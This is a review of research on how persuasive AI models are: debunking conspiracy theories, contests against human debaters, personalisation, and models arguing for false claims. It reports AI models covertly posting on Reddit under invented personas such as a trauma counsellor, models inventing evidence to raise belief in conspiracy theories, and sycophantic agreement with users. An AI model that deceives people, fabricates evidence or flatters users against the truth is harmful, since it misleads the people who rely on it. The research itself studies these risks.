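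Because almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, the model used a smaller share of its sentences for facts and reasoning than in debates about older theories. It used more for pointing out how little anyone knew yet, asking the participant open questions, and stressing the value of reliable sources. The researchers didn't vary these strategies at random, so they can't tell which worked. Another explanation they suggest is that people who believe a week-old theory also have little evidence, and may not yet be attached to it.

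One weakness of the Trump experiment is that 32 people quit the debunking group, compared with three in the pet conversation group and none in the fact list group. The effect remained when the researchers assumed that no one who quit had changed their mind. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the advantage over the fact list might be due to chance. The Kirk results held under the same assumptions.

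Evidence that debunking made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories is mixed. When a second gunman was found near Trump two months after the first assassination attempt, people in the debunking group had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk experiment, debunking had no detectable effect on participants' later beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church.

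### The benefit of standing by a correct answer

These experiments cover one of the four outcomes in the table of disputes between a user and an assistant, the one where the model is right and insists. The most useful measure of the benefit is the share of people who cross the midpoint. It was 25 percentage points higher with debunking than without it in the first 2024 experiment, and about 22 points higher in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. So for every 100 people who initially believe something false, a model that argues well for the truth brings between 20 and 25 more of them to the doubting side, though some move only slightly past "uncertain".

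The benefit could be larger in an ordinary dispute. The control groups discussed something else, but a model that gives in may agree with users that they were right, which could strengthen the false belief. Users may also be less attached to a wrong date or dosage than these participants were to their theories, which they had rated at about 80 on average.

Repeating the answer achieves much less than giving reasons for it. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed a person's own claims lowered belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Together with the weak result for the model without facts, this suggests that a correct assistant helps mainly by giving reasons. ChatGPT's voice mode gave Husk almost no reasons for its count of the letter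 e, and would have been nearly as unconvincing if the count had been right.

None of these experiments required the model to work out whether it was right. It was told to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and it was nearly always right because most such theories are false. About 1.2% of participants in the 2024 study named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and the model was told to argue against those too. These participants' belief seems to have risen slightly, but with so few people the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. When Dollman tried DebunkBot with the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute, the bot argued against that as well. People's willingness to follow a correct model therefore doesn't show that they can tell when a model is correct. In *AI can effectively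 promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models told to argue for conspiracy theories also raise belief in them.

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini mistakenly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before his death. Seven of these people were believers whose ratings counted towards the results. The experiment measured success as a fall in belief in a conspiracy, so anyone who gave up a theory about the murder because Gemini denied it had happened would have counted as a success. Leaving the seven out hardly changes the estimates, and they are too few to show whether the false denial convinced anyone.

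## Do models persuade better than people do?

Most of the experiments described so far compared a persuasive model with a neutral chat or another model, so they don't show whether a person given the same task would have done as well. Until mid-2025, people and models seemed about equally persuasive. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel found seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders and met their criteria. Across 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, they found no clear average difference.

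The studies used scales with 2 to 101 steps, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a slight correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind to about two points ahead.

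### Why the early studies disagreed

The researchers estimate that about three quarters of the variation among the 12 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether the model, the topic, or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained these differences. None had a significant effect on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In this combined analysis, conversation helped models a great deal (by 0.49), and models did worse on politics than on health.

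The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because the equation has six adjustable numbers and only 12 results to fit. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that it may be fitting noise. The equation also implies that, other things being equal, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than their successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

In the listed studies, every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is about debates, and another paper is about stories on health. The estimated benefit of conversation therefore depends on comparing those two papers, adjusted for their different topics. The *Levers* study is much better evidence that conversation helps, because it randomly assigned people to the two formats.

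### A contest with debaters and canvassers

The literature search for the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the contest between models and human persuaders mentioned earlier. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, models and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants.

The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. A computer randomly matched each arriving participant with a model that tried to persuade them, a human persuader who was online then, or a model that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all had instructions to persuade by providing information.

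| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and incentives | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary Prolific participants, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Four rounds of an online persuasion tournament, then a prize pool | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations over 1.5 hours | 4.6 |
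| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, the issues a week in advance, £140 an hour and the same prizes as the tournament winners | 5.9 |

The experts could also choose issues and research them beforehand, and they could win cash bonuses of £1,000, so they were very likely trying to be persuasive.

Selection and preparation helped people only a little. Elite debaters came 3.6 points closer to the models than random laypeople did. Skill also varied little within each group. Individual averages are noisy because each debater had only about 18 conversations, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much skill varied after allowing for chance. Across the groups, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points. On that estimate, an unusually gifted debater would beat the average debater by a point or two, which isn't enough to match the models.

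Some participants dropped out after the researchers had matched them with a partner. In the first two experiments, more dropped out when the persuader was a human than when it was a model. The models stayed ahead even under the least favourable assumptions about the missing answers, so the dropouts don't explain the result.

### Coaching, and a model at human speed

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI, even with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what a model would have written at important moments in their conversations.

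The coaching may have failed because it didn't remove the biggest difference between the debaters and the models, which was how much they wrote and how fast. The models wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while coached debaters wrote 59 words and took 110 seconds. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to the length and pace of the debaters in the first experiment, with a target of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

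The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words with 40% of the data in. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The models ended up at 55 words and 92 seconds.

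At this pace the models were 4.2 points less persuasive than at full speed, which put them about level with the coached debaters. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slower models more human.

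This is stronger evidence that claim density matters than the correlations in the *Levers* study, because here the researchers assigned the limit at random. It doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the limit also changed length and speed. But when Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words into the same equation, the number of claims predicted persuasion better, and once they adjusted for it, the difference between models and people was close to zero. Confident language didn't explain the models' lead, since they used fewer intensifying words than people did, though also fewer hedges.

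*Just the Facts* seems to contradict this: a model with shorter replies debunked conspiracy theories at least as well as one with long replies. Both findings can hold if each extra claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so if the number of claims explains the whole 4.2 points, each doubling adds about 2.6. The cut of about a third in *Just the Facts* was little more than half a doubling and should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points, which is right at the edge of what the experiment could rule out. A model that makes a dozen relevant claims may already achieve most of the available effect.

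Two rules of the contest favoured the models. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker can paste in a prepared paragraph of statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. This matters more here than it would in another experiment, because speed and length seem to produce most of the models' lead.

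It may also help explain why the earlier studies found no difference. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages, where a person can take their time and write as much as the model does. Anthropic's 2024 study also used single messages and found little difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other five comparisons in the meta-analysis used live conversations.

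### Getting people to give money

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, but the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence larger.

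So the lead extends beyond stated opinions, but the comparison somewhat favoured the model. The researchers chose the model that had done best in the earlier experiments and gave it a strategy that had worked in previous research on political action, whereas the canvassers had gained their experience in other settings. The stakes were also low. AppcoUK's campaigns had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and people may give £36 of their own money less readily than a few pence of a bonus they have just received.

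### What was left of the lead

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 of them answered questions about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The models were still 1.5 points ahead (0.5 to 2.4).

The models' effects kept at least as large a share of their original size as the humans' did. They might have been expected to fade faster, because long, instant replies leave little time for scrutiny, and psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered the four experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

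### The covert experiment on Reddit

Everyone in the contest had agreed to take part in research. A team at the University of Zurich wanted to study people who didn't know they were in an experiment, and chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who reconsiders even part of their opinion can award a "delta" to the person who persuaded them.

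According to its unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without disclosing that AI wrote the comments. It randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. The first gave models only the post. The second added another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, another model chose one by knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

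The first version earned deltas for 17% of its comments, the second for 18% and the third for 9%, compared with 3% for other users. In the draft, the second version ranks above 98% of the forum's most successful persuaders. The third version's lower rate is consistent with the *Levers* study, where training models to imitate persuasive conversations barely made them more persuasive.

The experiment was already over when the team told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025. The moderators informed users on 26 April, in an announcement that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that they would have refused permission, and that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" its ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without asking the commission first. The commission had also advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and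 to follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team did neither. In its instructions for profiling users, it falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The protests did stop the study's publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first defended the study's value and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The lead researcher received a formal warning. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

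The comments remained available, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them. In 42.9%, the model wrote as someone with an identity it could not have. These personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, although the category also covers milder claims, such as being a political centrist. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience. A language model classified the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions about identity. They did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas.

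These inventions are one reason the delta rates are a weak comparison between models and people. An honest user who has never been a trauma counsellor can't use that experience in an argument, so the rates reflect lying as well as skill in arguing. The other users were also a poor comparison group, because they included people who quickly wrote one line and people who had no particular wish to win, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts.

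Missing data may also have inflated the results. The team discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If users tended to delete posts when the argument went badly or annoyed them, the remaining posts overstate success. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletion was equally common in all three versions, the rates of 17%, 18% and 9% would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. The first two would still be well above the other users' 3%, though the same correction would lower that rate too. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the team did not control for bots, trolls or the way the forum's reward system works. Deltas also can't be converted into points of persuasive effect, because they are public gestures that the forum encourages, and users gave no ratings before or after.

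### What "out-persuades experts" covers

The firm result therefore comes from the contest, which shows that current models told to persuade are more persuasive than skilled, motivated people in typed conversations with strangers who are paid for their attention.

The models' advantage may depend on typing. The elite debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could have said nearly 240 words in that time, close to the models' 294. A spoken contest would remove most of the difference in output and let people use their voice and manner. Nobody has run one with these debaters, so we don't know whether they would win.

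The participants also heard only one side. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, where an opponent can answer each claim. Five raters judged every debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It scored higher than people on clarity and confidence but about the same on how convincing it was. Judging a performance isn't the same as measuring changes of opinion, but the result suggests that making many claims helps less when an opponent can contest them.

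The contest left out much of what human persuasion depends on, such as an existing relationship with a doctor or an old friend. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might have done better than the people they recruited. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion more widely, to include mass persuasion, building relationships and capturing attention, and argues that models probably don't yet surpass professionals outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside experiments.

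A campaign struggles to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention, but an assistant in a dispute with a user doesn't have this problem. The user started the conversation, wants an answer, and reads the replies without being paid. Usually no third party is there to object. The assistant can also produce 300 words in a moment, whether or not anyone has told it to persuade, and this kind of output accounted for most of the models' lead. The contest doesn't show how many claims an assistant makes when it is only defending its own answer, but it suggests that a user who types their arguments will be at much the same disadvantage as the debaters were. Participants in the contest were also largely unable to tell which of a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

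## Does knowing about the user make a model more persuasive?

In most experiments so far, personalisation, which means giving a model information about the person it is talking to, has added little or nothing to the model's persuasiveness. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can store what users tell them about their work, interests and values, and draw on it in later conversations. Many people expect this to make models much more persuasive. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), the political scientist Helen Margetts said that leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about the power of personalisation.

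### What "64.4% of the time" means

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans take part in short online debates. They randomly assigned each person a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was told to use these details to persuade. The researchers also grouped the topics into three levels by how strongly people tend to feel about them, which made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

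In the headline comparison, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that 81.2% more people were persuaded. If 30% of people who debated a human ended up agreeing more with their opponent, the odds would be 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people.

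The statement that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time expresses the same result in another way:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If a person who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data and a similar person who debated a human end up agreeing with their opponents to different degrees, there is a 64.4% chance that the first agrees more. The confidence interval for the odds corresponds to a range of 56% to 72%. The chance would be 50% if the opponents were equally persuasive. These figures exclude ties, which will be common because the agreement scale has only five steps.

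In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's lead was 0.36 steps on the 5-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But people in every other condition tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because writing arguments for a position makes it more convincing to the writer. So part of GPT-4's lead comes from people moving away from their human opponents' positions.

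### The comparison that matters

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than those of human opponents, which could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher). Human opponents didn't benefit from personal data. GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the data, but we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the data to tell whether the data made the difference.

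Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the figures in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, but the interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). They now write that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage from personalisation. The change from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the evidence was already weak because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates.

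### Larger experiments found less

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in political conversations, all with models instructed to persuade:

1. The model's instructions included the person's first rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
2. The researchers trained models further on conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This covered the rating, the explanation and nine other items, such as age, gender, party and trust in AI.
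3. A reward model used all of this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that was 8.5 points without it. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation did on average.

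Earlier experiments with single messages gave mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups, here using demographic and political data. The targeted messages were persuasive, but no more so than untargeted ones, and using more attributes didn't help. They suggest that the best case for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 may represent particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit in two experiments on immigration and schools, with 1,862 and 1,819 people.

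By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found an advantage for messages matched to people's psychological traits or political ideology, in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. In the last study, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, tailored to people whose personality profiles the researchers already had.

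### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the uncertainty in the smaller studies is taken into account. If the figures from the debate experiment are converted to a 0 to 100 scale, using the 0.36 steps as a guide, personal data made GPT-4 about 6 points more persuasive, with a range from −0.4 to 12. The 0.43 points of the *Levers* study lie inside this range. The studies that found no benefit don't contradict it either. A common rule of thumb for the number of people an experiment needs in each group is

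n = 16 × (s / d)²

where d is the difference to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the ratings, after allowing for first ratings. If s is 20 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes about 35,000 people per group. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed it.

Some of the remaining difference between the studies comes from what they measured. Matz and colleagues asked how persuasive people found a message and how much they would pay or donate, whereas the political experiments measured changes of opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also relied on perceived persuasiveness. In its first study, people rated real political advertisements from Facebook and gave higher ratings to those that suited their own openness to new experiences. An advertisement that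 suits someone's personality may seem persuasive without changing their mind. Willingness to pay is a better measure, but a preference for one pair of trainers over another is probably easier to shift than a view on immigration.

The type of data may matter too. Two critics of the microtargeting study, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or party won't help if the person doesn't care much about belonging to that category. They expect tailoring to personality traits and moral values to work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result doesn't rule out effective personalisation.

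Knowing a person's own reasons should help a model more than knowing their demographics, since it can answer the reasons directly instead of guessing them. In the 2024 debunking experiment, the model knew why each participant believed their conspiracy theory. But Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that every treatment conversation was personalised, so the experiment can't show how much this information contributed. They also describe how personalisation first looked like the most effective strategy in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, but a later experiment that included a group without it found no significant difference between the two.

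The *Levers* study did test giving the model people's own reasons, in the first of its three methods, and still found a gain of less than 1 point. This is probably because most people tell the model what they think and why within a few messages, so knowing it beforehand adds little. If so, the 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, and the 8.5 points already include the benefit of responding to what they say.

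This could also be why personal data seemed to help more in the debates. Participants there argued for an assigned side, so their messages didn't reveal their own reasons. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right arguments may have mattered more than in a long conversation. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary texts, and suspect that the personalised ones raised different issues. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored and generic messages made largely the same main arguments, and personal data can't do much if the model only uses it to reword them.

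### Assistants with a memory

All of these models had only a few facts about a stranger, whereas an assistant may have months of conversations with its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to this. In it, 992 people talked with a model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third group. The model's task was to give advice, not to change opinions.

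On the last day, participants received AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus partly depended on submitting plausible ones. People whose model had a memory or a profile accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others did, but those in the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17, or about a sixth of a standard deviation). This was an exploratory result among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. It deserves a proper test, because unintended errors, such as a wrong date or dosage, usually look plausible and are harder to spot than an impossible use for a paper clip.

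Personalisation also made people less willing to take advice at first. After the first session, both personalised groups reported following the advice less than the control group did, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's model had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so knowledge of the user can't explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues point to the instructions on how to personalise, which the models in both groups had from the start. Over the five days, people came to see the model as more competent and to feel closer to it at about the same rate in all three groups. This suggests that regular use builds confidence in an assistant even if it has no memory of earlier sessions.

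Referring to a user's background can also make an argument less persuasive. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 407 people in the UK read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and the budget that experts recommended for its risks. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for some people it said it would explain them in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, this tailoring reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points, although the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 13.5. When the assistant had a warm tone, full of praise and emojis, tailoring did not reduce its effect, but the warm, tailored assistant was still no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one.

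Tailoring made no detectable difference to what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The study had no group without an assistant, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway, and neither the experts nor the model had a correct answer. Still, the participants were in a similar position to a user who knows little about a subject and hears a confident case from an assistant.

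### A mistaken model that knows its user

For the models and methods tested so far, most of a model's persuasiveness therefore comes from something other than personal data. When a model argues for a false answer, knowing the user's age, politics or opinions probably makes its arguments only slightly more persuasive, though it may have a larger effect on whether the model argues for that answer at all.

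Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users when they shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases in all 14 models. The effect was weaker in long conversations. The profiles were synthetic and the test was deliberately demanding, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it built poor profiles.

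These results suggest that a model is more likely to give in to a user it knows about. That would limit the damage when the model is wrong, but inappropriate agreement means agreeing where the model should have objected, so the tests directly show a loss of correct objections. An assistant that knows a user well may be less likely to tell them that their belief about a medicine is mistaken.

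## Does a wrong argument persuade as well as a right one?

When a model objects to a user's belief, the model may be wrong. Users would have some protection if wrong arguments persuaded much less than right ones. The truth advantage is how much more arguments for true conclusions persuade than equally skilled arguments for false ones. If a model raises belief in a true statement by 12 points and belief in a comparable false statement by 5, the truth advantage is 7 points. If the truth advantage is zero, the model can mislead people as effectively as it can inform them.

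There are good reasons to expect right arguments to persuade better. Evidence for true statements is usually easier to find and more convincing, and psychologists have found that strong arguments sway people more than weak ones. Costello and colleagues add that models have made arguments almost effortless to produce, so the quality of an argument should matter more. But listeners can only judge how strong an argument seems. They can't look up a dozen figures mid-conversation, and an invented figure can sound as precise as a real one. A persuader who is free to invent evidence can also choose whatever would be most convincing, without being limited to the facts.

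### One model arguing both sides

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to find out which of these considerations is stronger. People who already believe a conspiracy theory can't show how well a model argues for it, so each participant named a theory they were unsure about and took part only if they rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to bunking, where the model argued that the theory was true, or debunking, where it argued that the theory was false. In three of the experiments, the instructions for both sides told the model to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

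| Model | Rise in belief after bunking, in points (95% interval) | Fall in belief after debunking, in points (95% interval) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% |
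| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) | 88.6% |

GPT-4o's arguments for mostly false theories (bunking) were about as persuasive as its arguments against them (debunking). Bunking was 1.5 points ahead in the first experiment, and debunking was 1.0 points ahead in the second. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a truth advantage (debunking minus bunking) of −0.3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 1.5.

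These experiments had no control group, so the figures are changes in ratings from before to after the conversation. If ratings drift down by 1 point on their own, the figures understate the effect of bunking by 1 point and overstate that of debunking by 1 point, which adds 2 points to the apparent truth advantage. A large drift is unlikely, though, because people who start near the middle of the scale can move up as easily as down.

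The newer models in the fourth experiment moved people further in both directions, and they also wrote at least twice as much. Claude did better at bunking and Gemini at debunking. Gemini may have done worse at bunking partly because in 12% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory as instructed. People may also have noticed some of its made-up claims, since Claude persuaded the most people while making the fewest false claims of the three. But three models are too few to establish a pattern.

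### Differences behind the averages

In the first experiment, bunking and debunking changed beliefs by equal amounts on average, but debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking shifted only 7% that far. Bunking led many people to think that their theory might have something to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give up their theory almost completely. Costello and colleagues suggest that true arguments may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind.

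Some of this gap may come from the limits of the scale. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40 points.

Debunking and bunking differed more clearly in how they affected what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when their own belief hadn't changed.

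Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This caution could slow the spread of false theories, but it offers less protection to someone who asks an assistant about a medicine, because they will probably act on the answer without telling anyone.

People could not tell from their impressions of the model that it was misleading them. In the first experiment, participants rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 on a 5-point scale), and said that it gave them more new information and was less adversarial. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after bunking. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust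 could be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent here, because a pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for debunking. Still, nothing suggests that people thought worse of the model after it misled them. One reason may be that participants chose theories they found partly credible, so a bunking model was agreeing with them.

People who trusted AI more weren't better at telling true from false either. Across the four experiments, their views shifted more toward both right and wrong answers. Frequent users of AI shifted their views less.

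### What a correction can undo

One participant in the second experiment rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49. GPT-4o gave the participant made-up evidence for it, and the rating rose to 99. The rating fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o explained that the trails behind aircraft are condensation.

Everyone in the bunking groups then had a second conversation to correct the first. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A new copy of GPT-4o then received the whole transcript, including the original instructions, and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level.

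The corrections more than reversed the rise in belief. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting level in the two experiments, and those who heard the false case first and then the correction ended about 6 and 10 points higher than they did. The false arguments may have had a lasting effect, or a correction aimed at particular claims may be less persuasive than a conversation devoted to refuting the theory. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

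In the fourth experiment, the debunking groups also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking survived it, so people weren't simply agreeing with whichever model spoke last. A second model told to look for errors can therefore undo false arguments without undoing true ones. But the conditions were favourable, because the correction came within minutes and the researchers knew which conversations needed one. When an assistant makes an honest error, neither the user nor the assistant has any sign that a correction is needed.

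### Restricting the model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its bunking fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Bunking now raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before. This produced a truth advantage of 6.4 points.

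Two different things happened. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. It often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in this group fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives x ≈ 7.8. Of the total reduction of about 7.3 points, then, around 4 came from weaker arguments and around 3 from conversations in which the model dropped the side it was supposed to argue.

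To isolate the effect of the arguments, Costello and colleagues also looked at only the bunking conversations in which GPT-4o agreed to argue for the theory. They compared these with debunking conversations about theories it would have been willing to argue for. Debunking was 3.1 points more effective, but the interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1, so the advantage could be very small.

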